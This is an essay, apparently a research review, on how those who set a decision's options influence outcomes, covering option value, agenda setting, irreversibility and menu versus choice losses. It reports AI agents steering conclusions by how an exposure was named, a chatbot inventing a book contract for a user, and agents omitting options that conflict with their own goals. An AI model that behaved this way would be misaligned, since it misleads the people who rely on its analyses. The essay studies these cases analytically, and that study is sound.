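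Reaching different conclusions from the same data can be reasonable. Suppose an analyst thinks it 80% likely that alcohol causes a cancer and 5% likely that a vaccine does, and then sees data that are four times as probable if the exposure is harmful as if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four. The odds for alcohol rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or 94%, and those for the vaccine rise from 1:19 to 4:19, or 17%. She has treated the evidence the same way in both cases. When Yang measured the agents' beliefs separately beforehand, all four did consider alcohol the more likely cause.

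Some of the agents, however, treated the evidence differently depending on the exposure. Claude Opus 4.8 chose an analysis that adjusted for visits or medication in 66% of the vaccination runs but only 6% of the alcohol runs. After first running the correct analysis, it issued an average of about four more commands in the vaccination runs and one in the alcohol runs. It seems to have kept looking when the result was unexpected.

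To check whether the agents believed that follow-up visits play a different role for vaccines, Yang made a second set of data in which the exposure was harmless and the wrong adjustment made it look harmful. GLM-5.2 preferred the wrong adjustment in 20% of alcohol runs and no vaccination runs, the reverse of its earlier pattern, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reversed in the same way. Claude Opus 4.8 never chose it under either name. Yang calls the overall evidence of motivated reasoning suggestive, which seems right.

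Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between alcohol and vaccination for GLM-5.2, the only model for which Yang reports this test. The gap fell from 88 percentage points to 72 when he told the model to estimate the total effect of the exposure, and to 54 when he also labelled visits and medication as "post-exposure" measures. He had almost told the agent which analysis to run, but it still found harm in only 46% of vaccination runs.

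Yang chose the names but did not ask for any particular conclusion, so the direction of the conclusions came from the agents. This experiment is therefore the strongest of these studies on unprompted steering. Someone who commissioned the vaccine analysis would read a competent report with real numbers and could not tell from it that the same agent would have reported the opposite about alcohol.

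### Good recommendations from a misread list

Kops and Tsakas (2026) prove in *Choice via AI* that even a perfect match between an AI system's recommendations and a user's own judgment can be misleading, so comparing the two may not reveal such problems. In their theoretical model, an AI system receives a menu of options, S, but may misread it as a different set, I(S). It then recommends whichever option it ranks highest in I(S). The only restriction is that if another menu, T, contains every option in S, then I(T) contains every option in I(S).

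Suppose the dean ranks Okafor first, Lindqvist second and Marsh third, and her AI assistant mistakes Marsh's file for Lindqvist's. When shown all three candidates, it sees only Okafor and Lindqvist. It recommends Okafor whenever Okafor is an option, and Lindqvist when the options are Lindqvist and Marsh. The dean agrees with every recommendation, but the assistant has never considered Marsh. We can infer from its choices that it ranks Okafor above Lindqvist, but not where it would rank Marsh. If it would rank him first, correcting the mistake would make its recommendations worse by the dean's ranking.

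The dean could discover the error by showing the assistant Marsh's file alone, because it would recommend Lindqvist, who isn't on the list. Kops and Tsakas similarly require the system to give a different answer for each option when it sees that option alone. With two more conditions that rule out inconsistent choices, this lets an observer work out both the system's ranking and how it reads every menu.

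Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee good recommendations. Suppose another assistant has the same ranking as the dean but reads Okafor's file as Lindqvist's, Lindqvist's as Marsh's, and Marsh's as Okafor's. It passes the test because it gives three different answers for the three files. But given Okafor's and Lindqvist's files, it recommends Lindqvist because it reads them as Lindqvist's and Marsh's. Given Lindqvist's and Marsh's files, it recommends Okafor, who isn't one of the options.

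This assistant picks Lindqvist over Okafor when they are the only two candidates, but picks Okafor when Marsh is also on the list. A chooser with a fixed ranking who reads the files correctly would never do that, so the dean can detect the fault by comparing the assistant's answers to different lists, without knowing how it read any of them. The same comparison wouldn't expose the assistant that only confuses Marsh with Lindqvist, unless she asked about Marsh alone.

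## Why irreversible decisions change the answer

A dean who compares an assistant's answers to several lists can catch its mistakes if she does so before she acts. If she finds a mistake later, the harm depends largely on whether she can still reverse her decision. A bad appointment lasts a year on a one-year contract but may last thirty with tenure. Economists, agenda theorists and philosophers have given quite different reasons why whoever sets the options should matter more when a decision is hard to undo.

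### Leaving "wait" off the menu

A town council is deciding whether to build a new ferry terminal. If the ferry company keeps its route, the terminal will be worth 100 to the town, and if the company leaves, the town will lose 60. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the company will announce its decision next year. Building now is therefore worth 20 on average, while dropping the project is worth 0.

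The council could also wait for the announcement and build only if the company stays. Waiting would be worth 50 if delay did not reduce the value of the benefits. If the council values benefits 10% less when they arrive a year later, waiting is worth 45, more than twice as much as building now.

The officer who writes the council's briefing paper lists two options, build or drop, and leaves out waiting. The councillors do the sums correctly and choose to build. Their choice loss is zero, but their menu loss is 25. If the officer wanted the terminal built, the omission helped her, because a council that waited would have built it only half the time.

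An officer who opposes the terminal can also leave out "wait" when the odds are worse. If the company has only a 30% chance of staying, building now is worth −12, so a council choosing between building and dropping the project drops it. Waiting would have been worth 27. The omission loses the most value, 33.75, when the chance of staying is 37.5%, because building and dropping the project are then equally good. Above about 86%, the council should build at once, so leaving out "wait" does no harm.

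Economists first worked this out for wild land. The standard references are Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the basic model. Someone can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and she learns the benefits of each choice at the start of the second period. If she replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages, she undervalues leaving the land alone, because she ignores the fact that she will choose after finding out. In symbols,

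E[max] ≥ max E

The left side is the average value of the best choice in each case. For the terminal, this is 50 before discounting (100 half the time and 0 otherwise). The right side is the highest average value of any single choice, which is 20.

Henry's example was a ring road through the public forests around Paris. He showed that planners who work with averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Fisher says this approach may seem irrational, but generations of cost-benefit analysts have used it, himself included. An officer can therefore leave "wait" out of her paper through ordinary professional habit.

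Building now is worth 20 to the council, and building a year later without learning anything is worth 18, so the delay alone loses 2. The announcement adds 27 to the value of waiting, which leaves a net gain of 25. Environmental economists often report the 27, which is the value of learning if you wait. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who wrote about business investment, use the 25, which is the net value of waiting when you will learn. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows that the two measures differ, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent. A council that wants to know how much it lost through the officer's omission needs the net figure.

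Waiting is worthwhile only if the council learns something from it, but the information doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. Suppose the company says nothing and the council can get only a consultant's forecast next year. Waiting for the forecast is still better than building now if the forecast is right more than about 65% of the time.

Evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. A survey of 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, suggests a larger effect. The compensation people would have needed to commit now, instead of a year later when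 they knew more, was over 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement. The sample was small, and the payments were hypothetical.

### When a mistake can be undone

Suppose the council can sell a failed terminal and limit its total loss to *c*. Building now is worth 50 − *c*/2, because the council gains 100 half the time and loses *c* the other half. Waiting is still worth 45. Leaving out "wait" doesn't hurt the council as long as *c* is 10 or less. Above 10, it lowers the council's expected payoff by (*c* − 10)/2, which reaches 25 when *c* is 60. If selling would still leave a total loss above 60, the council would keep the failed terminal instead.

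| Loss if the council undoes a failed terminal | Value of building now | Cost of leaving out "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 45 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 5 |
| 40 | 30 | 15 |
| 60 or more | 20 | 25 |

Real cases often fall in the middle of the table. According to the OECD chapter, a farmer who clears a primary forest may be able to grow a secondary one that looks much like it but has a different ecology.

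The threshold of 10 comes entirely from the benefits lost by delay, so it isn't a safe level of irreversibility for other projects. If the company were going to announce its decision in a few weeks and waiting lost only 1% of the benefits, the threshold would be 1. If waiting lost nothing, the omission would do harm if undoing the project cost anything. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* similarly concludes that slightly irreversible investments have much in common with completely irreversible ones and nothing in common with completely reversible ones.

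The example also treats the council as a single chooser that knows what it wants. When its members disagree, the chance to revisit a decision affects what a setter can get them to accept initially.

### Deadlines and second thoughts

The theorem that an adaptive setter gets her favourite outcome in manipulable decisions assumes a final round of voting. Ali and colleagues explain that she makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer in that round. She has no time left to propose another change, so voters can accept a modest one without fearing that a bigger one will follow.

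Their four-policy example has a different outcome if there is no last round and the group continues until the setter stops proposing changes or the voters reject one. The setter ranks the policies w, x, y, z, from best to worst. Majorities prefer y to z, x to y and w to x, but they also prefer both y and z to w.

If y is in place, the setter wants to move to x, and she can if one round is left. If there is no last round, the voters know she would go on from x to w. A majority prefers y to w, so they reject x and keep y. If z is in place, she can get y, because everybody knows the group will stay there, but she can't get any further.

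| Policy in place at the start | Result with one round | With three rounds | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | w | y |
| y | x | w | y |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

A setter who starts from y does best with three rounds, worse with one, and worst with no limit. Ali and colleagues prove that this ordering holds generally for finite lists of policies without ties, except where the number of rounds makes no difference to her. She therefore has a reason to invent a deadline, which they suggest she could do by creating a "crisis" or by bundling her issue with something that has a fixed date, such as raising the government's debt ceiling. When the group is dividing money by majority rule, it is enough for everyone to learn of the deadline three rounds ahead.

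An irreversible act sets a deadline that nobody has to invent. Once contractors have cleared the trees from the site, the councillors can't undo the decision with another vote. A chair who controls the proposals up to that point has the last round that the theorem requires.

Diermeier and Fong (2010), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, give an example of how reconsidering decisions protects a group. A chair, Ben and Chloe divide $10 in whole dollars by majority vote. This chair has a vote, and each of the three votes for any division that leaves them no worse off. The chair and Ben start with $3 each, and Chloe starts with $4.

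If the group votes only once, the chair proposes $7 for himself, $3 for Ben and nothing for Chloe. Ben agrees because he loses nothing. But if the chair will probably get to propose again, Ben should refuse. Once Chloe has nothing, she loses nothing by voting for a second proposal that gives the chair all $10. Ben therefore has to protect Chloe's share to keep his own. The chair can take only $1 from her, so he ends up with $4, and Ben and Chloe get $3 each.

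Being able to reopen the question therefore costs this chair $3. He would rather promise never to reopen it, but that promise is worthless without enforcement, which an irreversible decision provides.

Some real committees work without a final vote. In *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, Anesi and Seidmann (2014) note that the EU's Council of Ministers reaches more than 80% of its decisions this way, including on trade and budgets. They model discussion that ends when nobody is able or willing to change the current proposal. The Council does hold a final vote when a matter is urgent, or when a government wants to send a message to voters at home. The European Commission makes the proposals but has no vote, so it is a setter in the sense used here. The theory would then predict that the Commission gets more of what it wants on urgent matters. This would be worth testing, although urgent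 matters probably differ from others in many ways besides the procedure.

Unlimited reconsideration doesn't give complete protection. Anesi and Seidmann construct a case in which a winning coalition changes the current policy and every member of the coalition ends up worse off. A bad policy that an interest group bought early on can also last if nobody can profitably change it, as in the contractor's case described earlier.

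Ali and colleagues use the Bush tax cuts to show how a legislature can revisit a policy before it takes effect. The cuts passed in 2001 and 2003 were due to expire at the end of 2010, which would have raised tax rates. Before that happened, Congress extended the cuts through 2012, changing its earlier decision about rates in 2011 and 2012. Senator Dianne Feinstein called the expiry dates "critical to my decision to support this legislation" because they would let Congress reconsider the cuts.

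In this example, the expiry date reassured at least one legislator, so a setter who wants initial approval may do well to offer one. But it also created a deadline by which Congress had to act or see taxes rise, and a setter can use such a deadline. Congress can always revise tax policy, but it has limited time to set the rates for a particular year. Ali and colleagues think that negotiations with deadlines are widespread. For example, a legislature can't keep negotiating this year's budget into next year. If they are right, models without a deadline describe fewer real decisions than they seem to.

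### Choices that change the chooser

The council will learn what it needs to know from the ferry company's announcement. In some decisions, people can't get such information before they choose, because they can only find out what an option is like by living with it.

The philosopher L. A. Paul, writing about such choices in 2014, distinguished experiences that give a person knowledge she couldn't have had beforehand from those that also change what she values (summarised in Ji, 2026, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*). In 2006, Edna Ullmann-Margalit described "big decisions", which transform the person who makes them, often can't be reversed, and leave her thinking about the life she didn't choose.

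This is a problem for the idea of a menu loss, which depends on the chooser's own standards. Suppose Maya now values staying in her home town at 6 and emigrating at 4, but after five years abroad she would value her new life at 9 and the old one at 3. A careers adviser never mentions the jobs overseas. The menu loss is zero by Maya's present standards, since she would have stayed anyway, but 6 by the standards she would have had later. If Paul is right, Maya can't settle the matter by thinking harder today, and a setter accused of steering her could point to whichever set of standards suited him.

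Delay won't help Maya unless she learns something from it, but a trial might. She would learn a good deal from six months abroad, and she could still come home. Leaving out the trial may therefore be the adviser's worst omission, since a trial is worthwhile by either set of standards if the burden is small enough. Some big decisions, such as having a child, don't allow a trial.

Framing probably also has more effect on choices like these. Maya can't check a description of life abroad against her own experience, and people without firm views tend to be easier to sway. But the experiments that support this involved household chores, small sums and simple purchases, which are very different from emigrating.

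Ullmann-Margalit distinguished three ways people enter a new life. In Ji's account, a person who *opts* faces the change and takes it up as her own. Someone who *converts* moves to a new outlook in a way that overrides her own agency. Someone who *drifts* gets there by small steps without realising that she is committing herself. The three differ in how the person enters the new life, so a life she drifted into may still turn out well.

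### Big decisions with an AI adviser

Ji argues that AI systems can make conversion and drift look like opting, and calls this the "illusion of opting". Suppose a person follows advice from a system that ranks careers or scores their fit for a course. The person seems to have chosen, and may have had many options, but the system had already presented one path as realistic and responsible, on grounds the person couldn't examine.

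One of Ji's worries is that a confident numerical score can lead people to treat a question about what to value as a question about the odds. For example, a system might predict that a student has an 80% chance of getting a job after a certain degree. The figure could be accurate and useful, but she couldn't learn from it what it would be like to become the person who does that job.

The paper describes a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, claimed to be negotiating a book contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and named a place where he could meet an agent to sign it. He prepared for the meeting, but there was no agent and no contract. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

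This is a poor example of steering through options, because the chatbot gave the guard false information. He would have had the same complaint against a person who lied to him. Ji's other main case is a student who picks computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, just as AI is changing the entry-level jobs the degree leads to. The student may have had every option and an honest description of each. She misjudged the labour market, a mistake students also made before chatbots existed.

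Ji's argument fits better where a system ranks or leaves out paths for someone with few other advisers. A student whose parents and teachers know about universities can treat the system's list as one suggestion among several. A student without such advisers may know only the options on the list, and she will also find it harder to recover from a bad choice. The argument seems right, and it needs no special theory of agency, because people can't choose options they don't know about.

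The paper proposes three duties. Under "existential honesty", a system should admit what it can't predict and which values its advice assumes. Under "ecological rationality", it should fit its advice to the user's actual circumstances, including how well she could absorb a mistake. Under "counterfactual reparation", institutions should record why a system recommended a path and give people a way back to the paths they gave up. Designers should also keep alternatives visible until the user makes a choice she can't reverse. This last proposal is the most concrete, and it applies equally to people who set the options.

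Ji makes a conceptual argument without measurements. A researcher could test part of it by asking AI systems for advice about decisions that are easier or harder to reverse and counting how often they suggest waiting or a trial. Sturgeon and colleagues ran a similar test in which simulated users asked whether to do things like quit a job, but they scored whether the assistant handed the decision back to the user, not which options it mentioned.

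### More eyes on permanent decisions

People may compensate by taking more care over decisions they can't undo. A dean will probably read more files before she grants tenure than before she hires a temporary lecturer. If irreversible decisions attract enough scrutiny, the people who set the options could have less influence over them than over routine ones.

Some evidence suggests that people value flexibility when someone offers it to them. *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect* reports an experiment in which participants made a portfolio decision and later an investment decision. Those who expected to receive more information in between chose more reversible positions at the start, as Henry's theory predicts. But the experimenters offered the flexible positions and told participants that information was coming. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would ask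 for a flexible option that nobody had mentioned, or whether they look harder for missing options when a decision is permanent.

Waiting is at least an easy option to think of. The dean can't come up with Okafor as an option, but any councillor can ask why the town has to decide tonight. It is harder to know that waiting would be worthwhile. If the officer's paper leaves out the date of the company's announcement, a councillor who proposes a delay will seem merely timid. So an officer who wants the terminal built now has more to gain from leaving out the announcement than from leaving out the option to wait.

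A permanent decision may also attract more people with proposals. This helps if one of them can put "wait" to the vote, but it helps less if the group has a fixed number of rounds. Diermeier and Fong describe a 2006 model by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo in which many members take turns proposing how to divide benefits, in an order everyone knows. The last proposer has nearly dictatorial power. Extra proposers don't remove the setter's advantage in that model, so the group should pay close attention to who goes last.

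### When waiting is the risky choice

Once somebody has explained option value to a council, it can easily overlook what it would lose by delaying. In the terminal example, the council should build immediately if waiting a year would destroy more than 60% of the benefits or cause separate damage of more than 25, for example because the old pier might collapse. In either case, an officer who leaves "wait" off the menu does the council no harm.

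Some delays can't be undone either. The OECD chapter uses climate change as an example. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it could never recover, but greenhouse gases build up in the meantime, and it may not be able to reverse the warming that follows. Both choices are partly irreversible, so irreversibility alone doesn't show which is better. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the worst outcomes either. Waiting might provide better estimates, but that benefit has to be weighed against the damage done during the delay.

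A setter who opposes a project can use this by putting "wait for the next study" on the menu every year. Each study is informative enough to make waiting look sensible, so she never has to argue against the project. A council can limit her influence by deciding in advance what result would lead it to build, and what it will do if the study is inconclusive.

### Small steps

A setter who can't get approval for a large irreversible project may be able to split it. Suppose the officer divides the terminal into six stages, each adding 10 to what the town will lose if the ferry company leaves, and asks for approval one stage at a time. Each request looks harmless because, if that stage were the whole project, the loss would be exactly 10, and at that level the town would be no worse off for not being offered "wait".

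The effect of splitting the project depends on when the council learns about the ferry route. If the company announces its decision right after the first stage, the council can stop with a loss of 10 or carry on and gain 100. Starting is then worth 45, the same as waiting, so splitting the project serves the town as well as a delay would.

If the announcement comes only after the last stage, the council ends up in the same position as if it had approved everything at once. Before the first stage, waiting for the announcement is worth 25 more than going ahead. Before the third, with 20 already at stake, it is still worth 15 more. The advantage shrinks by 5 with each stage and is gone by the sixth. By then, a councillor who suggests a pause has no case, although she would have had a good one at every earlier meeting.

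Nobody at those meetings compared building the whole terminal with waiting, because they were only ever asked whether to approve the next stage. This is drift in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, and it can happen without anyone scheming, since large projects are often built in stages. To prevent it, the council would have to ask before the first stage what it would cost to undo all six stages, and when the ferry company will decide.

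## How losses from a bad menu compare with losses from bad reasoning

The councillors made no mistake but lost 25 because they never heard about the option to wait. Most of the employees in *Choose to Lose* overpaid even though a better health plan was available to them. Each side of the argument can cite cases like these. To find out which kind of loss is larger, researchers have to measure both in the same decisions.

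De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, who work in the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, call a setter's influence over a decision "selection power". They claim that in many regulated, high-stakes fields with irreversible actions, selection power is often a dominant source of risk compared with failures that come solely from weak reasoning or wrong objectives. They don't extend this claim to every AI system. Their simulations tested limits on an agent's influence but included no human choosers and no comparison with reasoning errors, so the claim remains untested.

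Selection power and wrong objectives are hard to rank by the losses they cause, because they usually cause them together. On one account, an agent leaves out a valid option when that option would be bad for the agent's own goals. An agent with exactly the same goals as its user would have no such motive. Weak reasoning is easier to separate from selection power, at least in theory.

### Splitting a loss in two

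The total loss from a decision is the value of the best feasible option minus the value of the option chosen. This equals the menu loss plus the choice loss, because the value of the best option on the menu cancels when we add them.

Suppose a hospital can buy one of four scanners, worth 100, 90, 60 and 40 to it. A purchasing officer draws up the list, and a board picks from it. A careless board that sees all four buys the best one 70% of the time, the second-best 20%, the third 8% and the worst 2%. On average it gets 93.6, which is 6.4 less than the best scanner is worth. A board that reasons perfectly but sees only the 60 and the 40 loses 40. If the officer hides only the best scanner, this board loses 10.

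The last two rows of the table assume that the careless board picks from a shorter list in the same proportions as before.

| Board | Scanners on the list | Menu loss | Choice loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60, 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Perfect | 90, 60, 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Careless | 100, 90, 60, 40 | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Careless | 60, 40 | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| Careless | 100, 90 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

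Even a board that picked one of the four scanners at random would lose only 27.5 on average, which is less than the perfect board loses with the worst list. But changing the values can easily reverse this ranking. If the second-best scanner were worth 99, the perfect board would lose only 1 if the best one were hidden, while the careless board would lose 4.6 with the full list.

The ranking also depends on how often the officer wants something different from the board. Suppose she has a stake in the third scanner in some purchases and hides the two better ones, but otherwise shows the full list. The average menu loss across all purchases exceeds the careless board's loss of 6.4 if she does this more than 16% of the time. If she hides only the best scanner, the threshold is 64%.

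### What better reasoning can fix

Better reasoning about a given list can't reduce the menu loss. More time, better arithmetic or a smarter AI adviser will at best get the board from the 40 to the 60. The board could also ask why the list has only two firms, but then it is searching for options, which people do rather badly.

Choice losses are easier to reduce if different people make different mistakes. Suppose three careless board members each pick independently from the full list. The board buys whichever scanner gets at least two votes, or draws lots among the three picks if all differ. Its average loss falls from 6.4 to about 3.6.

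Independent errors also partly cancel over many decisions. If each careless purchase is equally likely to put the hospital £1 million over or under its budget, then after 100 purchases the hospital will typically be about £10 million over or under. An officer who steers every purchase towards a scanner that is £1 million too expensive will put it £100 million over. Only the budget errors cancel, though. The hospital still owns every unsuitable scanner it bought, just as the insurer in Kahneman's example lost money on both its high quotes and its low ones.

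Choosers have to combine their judgments before they act. An AI agent can draft ten purchase orders and compare them, but it can't send all ten and keep the average. Hägele and colleagues make this point about agents that act in the world, where earlier steps often can't be undone. They expect random errors to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them.

### A setter who helps

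A shorter list can also help a careless board, as in the mattress example. In the last row of the table, the officer has removed the two worst scanners, and the board loses about a third as much as with the full list.

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 1,600 people who played a game about fighting a forest fire. At each step, the player put out the fire in one of the forest's 100 squares. An AI system rated the burning squares, and players could choose only from those it rated close to the best. The researchers tried dozens of definitions of "close". With the most successful one, players did about 30% better than people who could choose any burning square, on a score that roughly counts the squares lost to fire.

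They also did about 2% better than the AI system playing alone, so leaving them some choice helped. This figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best definition using results from the same games. But the 30% gain is large, and suggests that people lost much more through their own mistakes than when the system ruled out a good square.

The system in this game was better at the game than the players and had the same goal, but a purchasing officer may be no more skilled than the person choosing and may have a different goal.

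### Losses with two causes

It would be convenient if setters caused all the menu losses and choosers caused all the choice losses, but they don't.

Suppose the officer lists all four scanners but puts the 90 at the top and dwells on the running costs of the 100. The careless board now buys the best scanner only 50% of the time and the second-best 40%, and its average loss rises from 6.4 to 8.4. All of this is choice loss, because the best scanner was on the list, but the officer's framing caused the increase of 2. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz include framing in selection power, so they would presumably attribute the increase to the officer. Someone who worries about reasoning errors could attribute it to the board, which would have ignored the order if it had reasoned well. Both would be right, so anyone comparing the two kinds of risk has to avoid counting the same loss twice. One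 way is to give similar boards the list in random order and treat any extra loss under the officer's version as the effect of her framing.

Setters also make reasoning errors, which can produce a bad menu without any intent to steer. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) describes an Ohio agency with a growing backlog of benefit appeals. The director and his staff blamed the backlog on slow handling, so they looked for faster ways to handle claims and decided to process similar ones together. Claims were still taking a year when the director happened to discover that a legal loophole had increased the number of claims by accidentally making it easier to qualify. The legislature closed the loophole once he pointed it out.

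The staff missed that option because they never asked why the number of claims was rising, not because anyone hid it. Baer, Dirks and Nickerson, who study how organisations formulate strategic problems, cite earlier warnings that formulating a problem too narrowly can lead people to solve the wrong one. Better reasoning would have helped the Ohio agency a good deal, but only if it came before anyone drew up the options.

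### Pension funds, where both losses are measurable

In most decisions, nobody knows what the best feasible option was worth, so nobody can calculate the menu loss. 401(k) plans, a type of American workplace pension, are an exception. The employer picks a list of investment funds, and each employee divides her savings among them. Researchers can compare both the list and her choices with the returns of global stock and bond markets over the same period.

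Tang, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *The Efficiency of Sponsor and Participant Portfolio Choices in 401(k) Plans*, studied 1,003 plans with nearly a million members, using records from the investment company Vanguard. They tested whether adding any of eight broad market indexes to a plan's list of funds would have let its members do better, and in 94% of plans they found no sign that it would. They also calculated the best Sharpe ratio members could get from each plan's list. This ratio is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return fluctuates. On average, the plans' best ratio was only 3% below the benchmark's.

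The employees chose poorly from these lists. Tang and colleagues estimate that badly diversified portfolios could reduce an employee's wealth at retirement by as much as a fifth over a 35-year career. Employees would have done better by dividing their money equally among all the funds. The 3% and the one-fifth measure different things, so we can't simply divide one by the other, but the choice loss was clearly the more serious problem in these plans.

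Earlier studies reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that poor menus could cut long-term wealth by around half. Tang and colleagues point out that those studies used small, specialised sets of plans. But the plans they studied themselves all came from one company, and two of the four researchers worked there.

Their test was also mainly about diversification. Ayres and Curtis (2015), in *Beyond Diversification*, looked at fees as well in more than 3,500 plans, and found that fees and menu restrictions in an average plan cost investors 0.78 percentage points a year more than index funds would. At that rate, someone who saves the same amount every year for 35 years and would otherwise have earned 5% a year ends up with about 15% less. That is not far from the loss that Tang and colleagues attribute to employees' own choices.

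Some of the cost of high fees may come from employees' own choices rather than from the menu. Ayres and Curtis also found many "dominated" funds, which an employee can avoid if a better fund is on the same list. Their study separates losses due to menu restrictions from those due to investors' own decisions, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Is DOL Fiduciary a Solution in Search of a Problem* (2014).

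American law requires the people who run pension plans to act in the members' interests, so a setter with no such duty might cause larger menu losses.

### How managers find their options

Pension savers choose from a list of existing funds, but managers often have to find or invent their options. Nutt studied 356 decisions by managers in medium-sized and large organisations in the United States and Canada, on matters such as equipment, pricing and mergers. He interviewed key participants to learn how they had found their options, and checked whether each decision was still in use two years later.

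| How managers found an option | Decisions | Still in use after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Took a solution that was already at hand | 223 | 55% |
| Copied one other organisation | 25 | 59% |
| Combined the practices of several organisations | 21 | 71% |
| Searched the market once | 34 | 63% |
| Searched repeatedly, learning each time | 9 | 100% |
| Designed something new | 44 | 63% |

Managers developed more than one option in less than 20% of the decisions. Nutt reports a success rate of 70% when they did, compared with 56% when they didn't.

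One company in the study spent eight years on a solar heat pump that another firm had proposed. The project took that long because the company couldn't find a suitable material for a key part. Its chief executive never tried to redesign the pump without that part or looked for another way to heat homes efficiently. He gave up only when falling energy prices removed the reason for the project. Some other managers had a personal interest in the solution they proposed. Their organisations then put effort into justifying it, which kept people from considering alternatives.

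These results fit the view that menus matter, but they are weak evidence that a wider search causes better decisions, because Nutt didn't assign managers to search widely or narrowly. Managers with more time, more money or a friendlier board may both consider more options and find it easier to carry out the one they choose. Interviewees who knew that a project had failed may also have remembered the search as more careless than it was.

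Nutt's measure of success also has little to do with menu loss, because he counts a merger as a success if the organisation completes it, even if another merger would have been far better. Decisions that people accept score better on this measure. When managers involved the affected people in carrying out a decision, 80% of decisions lasted two years, compared with 53% when managers simply issued an order. That 27-point gap is almost twice the gap between having several options and having only one.

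Some of the figures are also shaky. Only nine decisions involved repeated searches, and if such searches succeeded 70% of the time, all nine would succeed about 4% of the time by chance. Among decisions that combined several organisations' practices, Nutt reports that 78% were in full use after two years but only 71% were still in use. Those figures can't both be right if he applied his definitions consistently.

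*The Identification of Solution Ideas During Organizational Decision Making* (1993) measured success more broadly, including a decision's merit and how long it took to develop. Across its 168 cases, combining ideas from several sources was again the most successful approach and again seldom used. This is some reassurance that the finding doesn't depend on how success is measured, but it isn't independent confirmation if the two studies share many cases. Neither study measured how well managers chose among the options they had, so we can't use them to compare losses from a bad menu with losses from bad reasoning.

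### An experiment that would rank them

A laboratory experiment could measure both losses directly, because researchers who invent the options know what each one is worth. Participants might choose one of twelve scanners for a simulated hospital to use for ten years. They could work out each scanner's value from its price, running costs and capacity, though this would take some effort.

Half of the participants would see all twelve scanners, and the other half would see four that a setter had picked. Half would have plenty of time and a calculator, and the others would have two minutes and no calculator. Half could switch scanners after the first year, and the others would have to keep their first choice. Combining these conditions in every possible way gives eight groups.

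If de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz are right about decisions like this one, replacing the setter's list with the full one should usually raise the average result among participants who can't switch more than giving them time and a calculator. Researchers should check this separately for strong and weak reasoners, since a full list might help people with calculators and confuse those without.

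If the researchers decide how bad the lists are, they also decide the result. The menu loss would be enormous if they hid the eight best scanners and zero if they hid only the second-best. Other participants, or AI systems, should therefore pick the lists. Paying some of them a commission on particular scanners, and others more when the hospital does well, would show how the menu loss grows as their interests diverge from the chooser's. The researchers also decide how weak the weak reasoners are by giving them two minutes, which may be much less than a real board would take. Ideally, they would recruit people who buy equipment for a living and let some of them work as they normally do.

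Menus may matter relatively more when a decision is reversible, although de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz make their claim about irreversible ones. Suppose the values in the original example are for each year. Over ten years, a careless board that can't switch loses 64 on average with the full list, and a perfect board that sees only the two worst scanners loses 400. If both can switch, and the careless board notices any mistake after one year, its average loss falls to 6.4. The perfect board still loses 400 because it doesn't know that a better scanner exists. The result could go the other way if people reason more carefully when they can't switch, or if the board tends to learn of hidden scanners within a year.

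Such an experiment would be cheap, though recruiting professional buyers would cost more. Straitouri and colleagues spent £5,280 on their study of 1,600 people. The same number of participants would allow 200 in each of the eight groups. If losses typically varied by about 20 points from person to person, that would be enough to estimate each group's average to within about 3 points.

A game still can't show how large these losses are in real institutions. A college could estimate them roughly by asking an independent panel to rate all forty applicants after the dean has appointed someone, then comparing the best applicant with the better of the two finalists. But this would overstate the menu loss, because the panel makes errors too, and the highest of forty ratings is likely to include a lucky one. If all the applicants were equally good and the panel's ratings had a standard deviation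 of 1 point, the highest rating would be about 2.2 points above average, and the higher of the two finalists' ratings only about 0.6. The college would seem to have lost 1.6 points by leaving out somebody who was no better than the finalists. To avoid this, it could ask a second panel, which hasn't seen the ratings, to compare the first panel's favourite with the better finalist.
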